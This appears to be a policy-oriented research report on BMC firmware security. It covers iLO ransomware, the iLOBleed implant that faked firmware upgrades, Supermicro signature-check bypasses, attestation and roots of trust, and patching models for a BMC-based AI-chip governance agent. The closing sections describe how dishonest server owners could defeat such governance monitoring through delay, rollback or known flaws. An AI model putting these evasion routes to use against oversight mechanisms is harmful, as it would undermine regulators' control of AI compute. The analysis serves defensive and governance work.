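In late April 2018, owners of HPE servers found ransom notes on the login pages of their iLO 4 controllers. The attackers claimed to have encrypted the servers' disks and demanded two bitcoins. iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* treated the encryption as fact, while SC Media's *HPE iLO 4 remote management interfaces targeted with ransomware* reported that it was unclear whether the attackers had encrypted anything. Researchers at the news site BleepingComputer suspected that the attackers really aimed to wipe the disks or distract from another attack, because the notes lacked the identification codes that ransomware gangs use to tell victims apart. But each note seemed to have its own Bitcoin address, which the attackers could have used to identify victims instead.

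iTnews also found 5,040 iLO 4 controllers exposed to the internet. That was the number of possible targets, and neither outlet gave a number of victims.

In November 2018, criminals began using JungleSec, ransomware that encrypted files on the server itself. According to Paganini's *Hackers infect Linux servers with JungleSec Ransomware via IPMI Remote console*, the evidence that they got in through the controller comes from two victims who spoke to BleepingComputer. One victim's controller still had the manufacturer's default password. The other victim had disabled the administrator account and could only suggest that the attackers had used a flaw. Paganini mentions no controller logs that would confirm how the attackers got in.

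The attackers demanded 0.3 bitcoin, and many victims reportedly paid without getting a reply. That means there were more than two victims, but Cyware's *JungleSec ransomware found infecting systems through unsecured IPMI* found no indication of how many. Neither of the two victims discussed here described malicious code in the controller's firmware. If there was none, reinstalling the operating system would have removed the ransomware, but the attackers could have returned through the controller unless its owner had secured it.

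### The 50 controllers in Lava's data

Lava's 2026 data included 50 controllers that appeared to be compromised, all of them iLO 4. Help Net Security describes a login page where someone had replaced the "Security Notice" text with a demand for 0.3 bitcoin. Whoever wrote the demand claimed to have encrypted the server's data, but nobody has confirmed this. The changed text is good evidence that someone gained control of the controller, but it doesn't show much about the disks, since an intruder could post the demand without touching them and hope that the owner paid.

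Some of the 50 cases Lava counted may be old. Shortly after Amnpardaz disclosed iLOBleed, Eclypsium found signs of ransomware on the login pages of 44 of the 7,799 exposed iLO controllers it counted. It illustrated this finding with a screenshot that a researcher had posted during the April 2018 attacks. If owners left the ransom notes in place for years, Lava may have counted some of the same machines again. Shodan's past records for the 50 addresses might show when each note first appeared.

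It is also odd that all 50 were HPE controllers, since most of the controllers in Lava's data were Supermicro's. Attackers may have concentrated on iLO 4, which had a well-known login flaw, or the notice panel may make tampering on an iLO unusually easy to see. The count would miss an intruder who took over a Supermicro controller and left its login page alone. The 50 equal only 0.14% of the 36,872 controllers Lava counted, but that is a minimum, because an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have no reason to post a note.

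### iLOBleed

Amnpardaz, a company based in Tehran, published its report on iLOBleed on 28 December 2021. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), the company had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers hid in a server's iLO firmware by disguising their code as one of the firmware's own modules.

By the time Amnpardaz discovered the implant, the attackers had decided to wipe the server's disks and cover their tracks. They had also set the implant to repeat the wipe at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the operating system and restored the data could lose everything again, with no obvious cause on the disks. Amnpardaz was surprised that anyone would use such expensive malware to destroy data, because the damage made discovery more likely.

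The evidence for what the implant did is fairly strong, although it comes from one company, Amnpardaz, which was able to examine infected firmware. According to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, Amnpardaz also published checksums, short fingerprints that others could use to recognise the same files.

Much less is known about the attackers and their victims. SecurityWeek reported that the targets were organisations in Iran and that Amnpardaz had shared nothing else about them. The implant may have been used only in Iran, or it may have been used elsewhere too and found in Iran because Amnpardaz works there. According to The Hacker News (2021), it was not known how the attackers got into the victims' networks. Amnpardaz did not identify the attackers but inferred from the malware's likely cost that they were a well-funded group.

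Accounts also differ on which servers were at risk:

| Source | Servers at risk |
|---|---|
| HPE | iLO 4 without the 2017 fix |
| Amnpardaz employee | Gen7 to Gen10, even with every update |
| Eclypsium | Gen8 and Gen9, possibly older models, and Gen10 if it accepts older firmware |
| Hulshof | iLO 4 and earlier, and Gen10 with default settings |

HPE (2022) pointed out in its bulletin that it had fixed the flaw in 2017, and advised customers to upgrade. Eight days after the bulletin first appeared, someone who claimed to work for Amnpardaz replied to HPE customers in a forum thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022). The poster wrote that they had found the implant itself only in iLO 4, on Gen8 and Gen9 servers, but that the attacks had also affected the firmware of fully updated servers from Gen7 to Gen10, partly because these servers could accept older, flawed firmware. Hulshof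 gives the same reason for including Gen10.

HPE described which versions had the flaw, while the employee described which servers an attacker could still infect. The employee's wider claim about Gen7 and Gen10 rests on a single forum post. HPE's advice to upgrade was sound for a clean controller, but it could not help an owner whose controller was already infected, because the iLOBleed implant stopped the upgrade.

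### Why the version number was wrong

An administrator usually confirms a BMC upgrade by checking the firmware version that the controller reports. The running firmware reports this version, and it also receives the new image, checks it, writes it to flash and displays the progress. An implant that controls this firmware can discard the new image, display the usual messages and report the new version number. iLOBleed did this, so an administrator could follow HPE's instructions, see the expected result and still have an infected server.

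Suppose an operator upgrades 10,000 controllers, 20 of which contain an implant of this kind, and the upgrade fails on 0.5% of the clean ones. About 9,930 clean controllers and all 20 infected ones then report the new version, while about 50 clean controllers report the old one. An operator who inspects only the apparent failures will find no infected controllers. The infected share is about 0.2% both before the upgrade and among the controllers that report the new version, so the check does not help the operator detect infection.

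An old version number is more useful than a current one, because an implant designed to avoid attention is unlikely to report an old version. Version checks can therefore find neglected controllers, but not well-disguised implants.

iLOBleed's authors gave the disguise away by leaving the old login page in place, a mistake that the next attacker could avoid. Amnpardaz's checksums do not depend on that mistake, but an owner can use them only with a true copy of the firmware. In January 2022 the Amnpardaz employee wrote that owners had no way to verify the firmware at all.

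Two weeks later, a post in the same thread announced an open-source scanner from Amnpardaz. *What is iLO?*, a product page from Amnpardaz's own security brand, Padvish, describes a tool that copies the firmware and compares it with a list of genuine versions. This is a much better test than checking the version number, unless an infected controller can supply a false copy. Hardware checks that do not rely on the running firmware could remove that weakness.

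The same problem affects attempts to measure how well owners responded. In *Report DIVD-2021-00039*, Janssen (2022) writes that the Dutch volunteers' scans found 8,315 addresses with vulnerable iLO systems on 1 January 2022 and 281 on 15 February, a fall of 97%. Kopriva's searches suggested a far smaller effect, but they counted exposed controllers, including any that owners had updated and left online. Because organisations usually take months to patch infrastructure, a fall this fast may mean that the second scan used a narrower test. Janssen does not explain how the volunteers decided that a system was vulnerable. If they relied on version numbers, a controller with a simulated upgrade would have counted as repaired.

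### Why so few cases are known

The number of publicly known attacks depends on three things:

known attacks = all attacks × share detected × share made public

If owners detected half of all attacks and made half of those public, five known attacks would mean 20 in total. If owners detected only 1% and still published half, the total would be 1,000. The public record does not include either share, so a short list of known cases is compatible with very different totals.

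Attacks may really be rare. A criminal who has already broken into a server's operating system can steal or encrypt its data with ordinary tools, and has little need for malware written for one maker's controller. Lava's results partly support this. The company matched common passwords to named accounts on 2,340 exposed controllers, which would be easy targets, yet only 50 controllers in its data showed signs of compromise. Cloudflare looked for malicious activity on its own controllers and found none, but it is only one operator, and an unusually careful one.

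The other explanation is that hardly anyone looks for these attacks. The Record noted that very few products could detect malicious code in iLO firmware. The known attackers also drew attention to themselves by encrypting files, posting ransom notes or repeatedly wiping disks. iLOBleed had been in use since 2020 and might have gone undetected for much longer if its operators had only copied data.

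Investigators may also know of some attacks that haven't been made public, as was the case when CISA listed AMI's flaw. Victims have good reasons to keep quiet, particularly if they rent servers to other companies.

Rarity is the more convincing explanation for the few reports of attacks that cause visible damage, because owners notice when their servers stop working. Even then, an owner might blame the operating system, reinstall it and never learn that the attacker came through the BMC. For implants that only collect data or stay dormant, the lack of known cases is very weak evidence of rarity, because almost nobody has been able to detect them.

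Inspecting a random sample of controllers would do most to show how common implants are. Investigators would read the firmware directly from each controller's flash chip and compare it with the maker's original. If they found no implants in 3,000 controllers, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%, because the upper limit when none are found is roughly three divided by the sample size. Among a million servers, that would still allow up to 1,000 infected ones. The sample would have to be random because owners who volunteer for an inspection probably take better care of their controllers than those who refuse.

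Records from companies that investigate break-ins would be easier to collect. They would need to include how often investigators examined the BMC and how often they found an infection. If investigators had examined thousands of BMCs and found almost no infections, attacks would probably be rare. If they had examined only a few dozen and found several infected, lack of inspection would more likely explain why so few attacks are reported.

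The owners of the decoys in Moore's scan could also help by sharing their logs, which should show how often strangers try to take over what looks like an exposed BMC and what they do once inside. But decoys on the internet mostly attract attackers who scan for easy targets, so the logs would reveal little about intruders already inside a company's network.

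## Tests of signed updates, rollback protection and attestation

A compromised controller can report any version number, so an operator needs evidence from a part of the machine that an intruder could not rewrite. A root of trust, a small piece of hardware with fixed code that runs before any replaceable firmware, can supply that evidence. Server makers build other protections on it, including secure boot and attestation. Tests of shipped servers have found serious flaws in the code that implements some of these protections.

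### From the first code to a signed report

The process starts when the controller gets power:

1. The chip runs boot code that its manufacturer fixed in the silicon. No update can replace this code.
2. The boot code reads the first piece of firmware from flash and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware. Engineers call this a measurement.
3. That firmware measures the next piece before starting it, and so on until the controller's operating system is running.
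4. The hardware signs the measurements with a key that only this chip has.
5. A verifier, which is a separate computer, checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

Attestation records which software the controller started. With secure boot, each stage of startup checks the maker's signature on the next piece of software and refuses to start it if the check fails. A chip may support one without the other.

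An implant such as iLOBleed, which displayed false version numbers, could not change a measurement that trustworthy code had taken before the implant ran. But this protection depends on the code that takes the first measurement, which serves as a root of trust. NIST, the US standards agency, says in the 2017 draft of its firmware guidelines that people have to trust a root of trust because they could not detect its misbehaviour.

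CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a specification for an open-source root of trust that companies can build into data-centre chips, gives a detailed version of the signing step. The chip starts with a secret that its manufacturer stores during production. Each stage of firmware then gets its own secret, calculated from the previous one. In simplified form:

secretₙ = HMAC(secretₙ₋₁, measurementₙ)

HMAC combines a key with some data, and nobody can calculate the result without the key. The chip derives each stage's signing key from that stage's secret, and the previous stage issues a certificate that records the measurement. Changing the firmware changes its measurement, and therefore its secret and signing key, so the altered firmware can't sign as the original. But a compromised early stage could calculate the secrets of later ones, so the chain has to begin with code that nobody can change.

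Caliptra's fixed code can store at most eight measurements before Caliptra's firmware starts. If the surrounding chip needs to record more, the specification requires it to disable attestation until the next full restart. A verifier then gets no report, which is safer than an incomplete one that looks normal.

The verifier and the device also need a common way to communicate. DMTF, which maintains Redfish, publishes a standard for this, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). A requester sends the device a random number and requests its certificates and measurements. The device signs the number together with the measurements, so an attacker cannot record a valid reply and reuse it later. Caliptra can provide the signatures for a device's SPDM software.

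In a server, the BMC often acts as the requester and checks the GPUs, network cards and other parts. Something outside the BMC then has to check the BMC itself. If an operator relied on the BMC's summary of the results, an intruder who controlled the BMC could report that every part had passed.

### What each protection stops

In 2018, NIST released the final version of SP 800-193, its guidelines for protecting firmware, detecting changes to it and recovering from attacks. The draft covers BMCs. It calls a platform "Protected", "Recoverable" or "Resilient" depending on which guidelines all of its critical devices meet, so a single weak critical device can keep a server from qualifying.

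| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | installing firmware that the maker did not sign | flaws in signed firmware, stolen signing keys |
| Secure boot | starting altered firmware, even if someone wrote it directly to flash | attacks on firmware that is already running |
| Rollback protection | installing an older, genuine version with known flaws | flaws in the current version |
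| Attestation | changing firmware without the verifier noticing | flaws in approved versions |
| Recovery | lasting damage from corrupted firmware | the flaw that let the attacker in |

The maker's signature on an update normally shows who produced it, but not whether anyone with authority wanted to install it. NIST treats that as a separate question, settled by the owner's permission. On many BMCs, anyone with an administrator's password can give that permission. Caliptra is stricter about its own firmware, which both the vendor and the owner must sign.

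Signed updates also depend on the maker keeping its private key secret. Someone who stole the key could sign malicious firmware that every controller would accept. NIST's draft therefore says that makers need a way to recover from a stolen key. The maker can replace the key if the controller's list of accepted keys can be updated, but attackers could then try to tamper with the list. A permanent list prevents tampering but also stops the maker from removing a stolen key.

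Rollback protection is necessary because an old firmware version keeps its valid signature after someone finds a flaw in it. NIST's draft says that an update mechanism must be able to block unauthorised returns to such versions. Operators sometimes have a good reason to go back, for instance when a new release breaks something, and NIST suggests that makers could require a person at the machine to approve the rollback. The draft also allows a device to accept firmware without a signature check if someone at the machine approves the installation. NIST warns that this exposes the device to rogue administrators, and the same exception would help an owner who wants to defeat a governance agent.

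Recovery usually means restoring a known copy of the firmware from a second flash chip or over the network. NIST notes that if the stored copy has the flaw that the attacker used, the attacker can break in again. It adds that overwriting the damaged firmware may destroy evidence of how the attack happened.

### Valid reports from vulnerable controllers

A valid attestation proves only which firmware version a controller is running, so a version with a known flaw can pass. Suppose an operator has 10,000 controllers that support attestation, of which five run altered firmware and 600 run a genuine version with a known flaw. If attestation works correctly, the verifier rejects the five. It accepts the 600 until somebody removes their version from the approved list. After that it rejects them too, but this does not fix the flaw.

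The 18 flaws NVIDIA found in AMI's firmware were all in genuine code, so a verifier that had approved that version would have kept accepting it.

A second limit is the age of the measurements. According to CHIPS Alliance, chips use Caliptra during startup and upgrades. A BMC may go months without restarting. If a controller last started 200 days ago, its reply to today's request carries a new signature on measurements that are 200 days old. The random number in the request shows only that the signature is recent. If an intruder broke into the running firmware yesterday without changing the copy in flash, the report would not show it.

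Restarting controllers regularly would limit how long such an intruder could stay, but the intruder could return through the same flaw. Some attackers would not need to return, because they could have left themselves an account or changed a setting. According to NIST's draft, malicious parties may use a device's normal interfaces to make valid but harmful changes to its configuration. Measuring the code would not reveal these changes unless the designers had included the configuration too. It also would not have flagged the 269 HPE controllers that had the last iLO 4 firmware and a factory password, even if that hardware had supported attestation.

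The attestation report is also accurate only if the measurements in it are. Caliptra measures its own firmware but relies on the surrounding chip for measurements of most other code. The specification lists false measurements from the chip as a threat but leaves the countermeasure entry blank. In practice, the chip's designer has to make sure that the first code the chip runs is sound and cannot be changed.

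Physical access weakens the guarantee further. CHIPS Alliance says that a reasonably skilled attacker with access to the machine can bypass detection by a root of trust that is a separate chip on the motherboard. One inside the processor is much harder to defeat. A separate chip may be enough for a data centre worried about remote intruders, but it offers less assurance to an outside party who doesn't trust the people with physical access to the servers.

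### Supermicro's three attempts at a fix

Supermicro's BMCs check the signature on a firmware image before they install it. In January 2025 the company released patches for three flaws in that process. The most important was CVE-2024-10237, which, according to Supermicro, allowed an attacker with a modified image to bypass the signature check.

The patch was incomplete. In September 2025, *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that researchers at Binarly had bypassed it and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly also bypassed Supermicro's second round of fixes, and Supermicro released a third in January 2026. The table tracks one of the boards Binarly tested, the X12STW-F.

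| Fix made public | Firmware version | Binarly's result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 01.06.17 | incomplete |
| September 2025 | 01.07.09 | incomplete |
| January 2026 | 01.08.08 | effective |

Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, found that the second fix for this board removed the checks Supermicro had added in the first. A test that repeated the original attack on each new release might have caught the removal.

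An operator who installed every update on its release day would still have had a faulty signature check for about a year after the first disclosure. The server maker was responsible for all of that delay, and the version number would have been current throughout.

Supermicro rated the last two flaws 7.2 out of 10, lower than a login bypass, because an attacker needs administrator rights to use them. They are less urgent on a controller with a strong password and no other flaws. But a signature check exists largely to limit what someone with administrator rights can do. Without it, an intruder who guesses a password or uses one of the login bypasses found in 2026 may be able to install firmware that survives a password change. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* adds that an attacker could trick a legitimate administrator into installing a malicious image, and could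 then reach the host's operating system.

Ivanov recommends comparing the hash of a downloaded image with the one the maker publishes. During the year of incomplete fixes, this check would have protected an honest administrator from a tampered download, but it would not have stopped an intruder who uploaded an image directly.

The hardware did not make up for the faulty software. On the X13SEM-F, a newer board, Binarly's modified code ran even with the board's root-of-trust feature on. Supermicro also says that one of the September flaws could let a crafted image get past the checks of "RoT 1.0", its name for a version of that feature. A root of trust protects only the stages that its designers connect to it correctly, so listing one on a specification sheet doesn't show that every stage is protected.

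The fixes of January 2026 appear to be sound. Ivanov reviewed the code for both boards and concluded that it closed the flaws and also blocked a return to earlier versions. Two weaknesses remained:

- Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, so the older, flawed images still have valid signatures. Only the new checks keep them out.
- On the X13SEM-F, the new check runs in the controller's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier checks ran in a more protected area. An intruder who already has full control of that system could potentially bypass it.

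Supermicro confirmed the flaws, assigned CVE numbers and credited the researchers. It said it knew of no malicious use. Binarly sells a product that looks for flaws of this kind, so it benefits from publicity about them, but that is little reason to doubt findings that Supermicro has confirmed.

The third round affected about 120 products, from the X11 generation to the current X14. They include the X13DEM, the board in the two AI servers that Lava found on the public internet, and the H13DSG-OM, which Supermicro's *Security Center* identifies as a product for AMD's MI300X AI accelerator. Both boards were also on Supermicro's September list, so an owner who had installed the September fix on either one had to update again in January. Some models also need a transitional firmware version before they can accept the final one.

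This one company's history is unusually well documented because the same researchers kept returning to the same code, but it can't show how often such checks fail elsewhere. Moore reported in 2026 that checks on firmware or configuration files had failed in several makers' products, although even with full control of a controller, the team found it difficult to gain control of its firmware.

### Which servers have these protections

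Most servers sold since 2022 probably have some of these protections, but the main evidence is makers' feature lists. Supermicro lists a silicon root of trust, signed firmware, automatic recovery, rollback protection and remote attestation among the security features of its X12, X13 and X14 Intel products and its H12, H13 and H14 AMD products. It also lists SPDM, which it planned to add in late 2024, and warns that some features may not apply to every product.

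X11 products are not on that list, but their controllers do check signatures, because the flaws that Binarly reported could exist only in controllers that do. HPE's protection also differs by generation, according to Hulshof's case report.

| Servers | Protection against older firmware |
|---|---|
| HPE before Gen10 | not available |
| HPE Gen10 | available, but not with default settings |
| Supermicro X12STW-F and X13SEM-F | confirmed by Binarly in the January 2026 firmware |
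| Other Supermicro X12 to X14 and H12 to H14 | listed by the maker, with possible exceptions |

The H13DSG-OM, a board used in AI servers, needed two rounds of fixes to its signature check within about four months, even though Supermicro advertises the full set of protections for that generation. A buyer comparing feature lists would have had no warning of this. An independent test of the specific board and firmware version is much better evidence than a feature list, but few such tests are public.

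Caliptra will take longer to reach installed servers. Microsoft set up the project with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022. The first version focused on chips that handle customers' data, such as processors and accelerators, and version 2.0 was the first to cover BMCs. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the hardware design for version 2.1 in October 2025, but operators can't use a design until it has been built into a chip and the chip into a server. Google and Microsoft have committed to putting Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips, but a root of trust in the main processor doesn't by itself measure the firmware of a BMC next to it. Axiado, a chip company, has built Caliptra into a control chip for data-centre equipment. Very few of the BMCs now in service can contain Caliptra.

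### Do operators switch them on?

Nobody seems to have published a count of controllers with secure boot enabled, or of operators that check attestation reports. The large scans of 2026 don't provide either count. An outsider can read a login page or ask for a version number, but usually can't tell whether the boot code would reject altered firmware.

Indirect evidence suggests that firmware protections are used inconsistently. Ivanov advises administrators to enable root-of-trust features on hardware that supports them, such as ASPEED's AST2600. This advice would be unnecessary if every manufacturer enabled them by default. HPE's Gen10 is further evidence, since it defaults to the weaker setting.

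Cloudflare is a more surprising case, because it takes more care of its controllers than most companies. When it described its response to the Quanta flaws, it already used a hardware root of trust to secure the host's startup, but Chamorro and Weekly presented the same protection for the BMC as a plan. Cloudflare may well have finished the work since. Smaller operators were probably no further ahead at the time, given that a company with its own firmware team had not yet done this.

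Attestation requires more work from an operator than secure boot, which needs no attention once it is set up. The operator has to run a verifier, collect the approved measurements for every model and firmware version, and investigate each failure. An operator that builds its own firmware also has to produce the approved measurements for it. Each controller needs its own private key, so attestation can't use the shared firmware keys that Moore found on 13,669 devices.

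### What a firmware update can add

Some of these protections are software, so a maker can add them to servers already in use. Others depend on circuits or permanent memory in the chip, which an update cannot add.

| Protection | With a firmware update | When it needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check on updates | yes | not normally |
| Rollback protection | yes, as a software check | if it must resist someone who can rewrite the flash, and the chip can't permanently record a minimum version |
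| Secure boot | only by enabling a feature the chip has | if the chip's fixed boot code can't check signatures |
| Attestation | the SPDM software, if the chip can measure and sign | if the chip has no protected secret or fixed measuring code |
| Automatic recovery | only if there is space for a second copy | if the board has no spare flash |
| Caliptra | no | always, because it is part of the chip |

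An update alone cannot reliably secure the first step in the boot chain. It can install new checking code, but that code sits in flash, and an attacker who can rewrite the flash can remove it. Only something outside the flash can verify the code reliably. Cloudflare, for example, expected to need newer BMC chips and separate security processors to extend secure boot to the controller.

A separate security processor can partly make up for the limits of an old BMC chip. NIST's draft allows a device without its own root of trust to rely on another device that has one, if that other device meets the guidelines and the two communicate securely. The security processor must be able to inspect the BMC's flash before the BMC starts, so the board's designer has to plan for it. This makes it an option for the next server model, but rarely for servers already installed.

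AI servers are therefore in a better position than installed servers in general. Many date from 2022 or later, and Supermicro's recent boards use the AST2600, which supports a root of trust. The remaining work on those machines may mostly be installing the correct firmware and settings. A server with an iLO 4 controller lacks the hardware for a root of trust and has no prospect of new firmware.

Even where an update is enough, an implant like iLOBleed could discard it. Before relying on newly added checks, an owner therefore has to confirm that the controller is clean, either by reading its flash chip directly or by using a root of trust that was active before any intrusion.

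## What the evidence means for a governance agent on a large installed base

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 would run governance software on the AI chip itself or in the server's operating system. None of the prominent ones seems to propose running the agent on the BMC, so the main argument for using the BMC is still that it is already in the server. The evidence on BMC firmware also matters to the other designs, because they too need updates to reach machines that somebody else owns, and an intruder who controls the BMC can interfere with software on the host. When NVIDIA's security team tested AMI's firmware, it used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change how a server started, and got a command line on the host without any of the host's passwords. Secure Boot was off on that server, but the team could also turn it off by writing to the host's flash through the BMC.

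### Proposals and what they assume about updates

In January 2024, RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Secure, Governable Chips*. As Ansari describes them, RAND noted that NVIDIA's H100 chips already count their operations and memory accesses, and that a licence could cap such counts. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. Ansari considers reused counters the weakest design against a determined opponent, because firmware can reach them and engineers built them for debugging. An agent on a BMC would share that weakness, since it would get its GPU readings through firmware.

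*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of updating governance firmware on a working chip without making the chip easier to attack. Later proposals vary in how well they deal with updates.

The US Chip Security Act is the closest to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill's mechanisms could include export certificates, software authentication and regular location checks through a server. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act. In mid-November it was still only under consideration for that bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip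 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, such as an audit. The requirement applies to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover a server that stays where it is. Companies would have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's status, after a "reasonable time" to check or repair it. None of the provisions Rehman quotes sets a time limit for installing security fixes. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June, would start with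 an assessment of possible mechanisms, so the choice of technology is still open.

The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips and argues that adding location software to the data the chips already send takes "minimal technical change". That may be true of writing the software, but it would also have to be installed on every server and replaced whenever someone finds a flaw.

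NVIDIA already has an agent in service, called Fleet Intelligence, which it offers free to owners of its data-centre GPUs. The owner installs it on the host with ordinary Linux tools, and it sends readings on power, temperature, use and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service. It can't change any settings. NVIDIA originally announced the service as opt-in and said that its GPUs contained no kill switches. However, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US must now use it to prove where their chips are.

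Other designs would do more of the work on the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a protocol in which servers at known locations time a chip's replies and use the delay to estimate how far away it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers limiting how many accelerators an owner can connect together. The table compares four designs by what they need from updates. A guarantee processor is a secure processor that would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor everything entering or leaving the chip.

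| Design | Where the software runs | What it needs from updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | host operating system | owners install new packages |
| Timed location checks | chip firmware, with the host's processor relaying messages | chip makers add the protocol and owners install it |
| Offline licensing | chip firmware | owners can't go back to firmware without the licence check |
| Guarantee processor | new hardware beside the AI chip | little from installed servers, which can't use it |

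Fleet Intelligence probably has the shortest patch latency of the four, because NVIDIA writes the agent and nobody has to adapt it to each motherboard. An agent on the BMC would be harder to keep up to date than any of the software in the table, because its fixes would also have to pass through the firmware supplier and the server maker.

### How far the evidence applies to AI servers

The scans and remediation records mostly cover ordinary corporate equipment, some of it very old. AI servers are newer, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies of that size can automate updates, and some build their own BMC firmware. They may patch half of their vulnerable systems within weeks, compared with the medians of months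 that Qualys reports for infrastructure, but none of them has published figures to confirm this.

The remaining owners are harder to describe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners and attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Some of these companies may be excellent at maintenance, but as a group they are probably closer to the organisations in Moore's corporate sample than to Google. The GPU rental company in Lava's study, which had factory passwords on two exposed servers, belongs in this group.

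Newer servers also share firmware with older ones. AMI's code runs on both AI servers and ordinary ones, and Supermicro has had to issue repeated fixes for boards that hold AI accelerators. A server that a large cloud company bought in 2023 may belong to a smaller company by 2030, perhaps without a support contract. If owners keep AI servers long enough, some could go unpatched for years, like the HPE controllers that still lacked the 2017 login fix nine years later.

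Ownership data is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major specialised AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A rule about AI training might therefore apply to a developer while the duty to update controllers falls on the company that owns the servers. Customers can also be a threat to the controllers. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that someone who rented a whole server could leave malicious BMC firmware in it for the next customer.

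The published evidence probably overstates the problem for the five largest owners but describes it fairly well for many of the others. That matters because a smuggler, or a company hiding a training run, seems more likely to operate among the other owners.

### A fleet of one million accelerators

Suppose a governance agent runs on the BMCs of 125,000 servers with eight accelerators each, one million accelerators in all. Someone publishes a serious flaw in the firmware, and a fix is available for every model the same day. Owners never patch 10% of the servers, and the others have a half-life of 90 days. With the remediation formula, the share still unpatched after t days is:

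S(t) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 2^(−t/90)

After 30 days, 81% of the servers still lack the fix. The share falls to 55% after 90 days and 15% after a year, when about 19,300 servers with 154,000 accelerators remain unpatched. These assumptions are more optimistic than some of the evidence supports. Qualys' medians suggest a half-life of four to eight months for BMC firmware, and server makers have often taken weeks or months to release a fix.

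The next table varies both assumptions.

| Half-life | Never patched | Unpatched at 30 days | At 90 days | At one year | Accelerators at one year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 1% | 23% | 2% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 14 days | 10% | 30% | 11% | 10% | 100,000 |
| 90 days | 1% | 80% | 51% | 7% | 70,000 |
| 90 days | 10% | 81% | 55% | 15% | 154,000 |
| 90 days | 20% | 83% | 60% | 25% | 248,000 |
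| 180 days | 10% | 90% | 74% | 32% | 321,000 |

In the first three months, the half-life matters far more than the share of servers that never get the fix. By the end of the year, finding neglected servers does more good than patching the rest faster. With a 90-day half-life, cutting the neglected share from 10% to 1% leaves 70,000 accelerators unpatched, while cutting the half-life to 14 days and keeping the neglected share at 10% leaves 100,000.

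A single figure for the whole fleet can look reassuring because the largest owners patch quickly, even if smaller owners do not. If the five largest owners held 71% of this fleet and matched the top row of the table, while everyone else stayed at 90 days and 10%, only 17% of the servers would be unpatched after 90 days and 5% after a year. But the smaller owners would hold 86% of the accelerators still unpatched at the end of the year.

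The calculation also assumes only one flaw. Supermicro's three rounds of fixes for its signature check came about six months apart on average. If a new serious flaw were disclosed every 180 days, and each update included all earlier fixes, the unpatched share would return to 100% at each disclosure and fall to 32.5% by the next. On average, 59% of the fleet would have a known serious flaw, even though every willing owner was steadily installing updates.

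Even if owners left only 5% of the servers unmaintained, those 6,250 machines would hold 50,000 accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-class chips. The 50,000 accelerators would form a very large cluster if they were in one place, but would be much less useful for training a big model if they were scattered across hundreds of companies. A regulator would therefore need to know who owned the unpatched servers as well as how many there were.

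An unpatched controller can still run the agent correctly. In the basic case, somebody could use a known flaw to defeat the agent on 15% of servers, though perhaps nobody will ever try on most of them. How many people would try depends largely on what the servers' owners want.

### Owners who want the agent to fail

A careless owner loses track of servers or keeps postponing maintenance, but would have no reason to resist if a regulator pointed out the missing updates. An owner who is hiding something has a reason to keep the old firmware. Patch statistics contain almost no information about owners like that, because most of the organisations in Qualys' records wanted their machines patched and were slow anyway.

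A dishonest owner's simplest tactic is delay. The owner can say that engineers are still testing the update, which is plausible because honest operators also take months. On day 90 of the basic case, 68,750 servers still lack the fix, and 100 of that owner's servers would not stand out among them.

The owner can also install the update and later roll it back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that H100 AI chips appear to have rollback protection, but that it is probably not secure enough and governments might need new chips.

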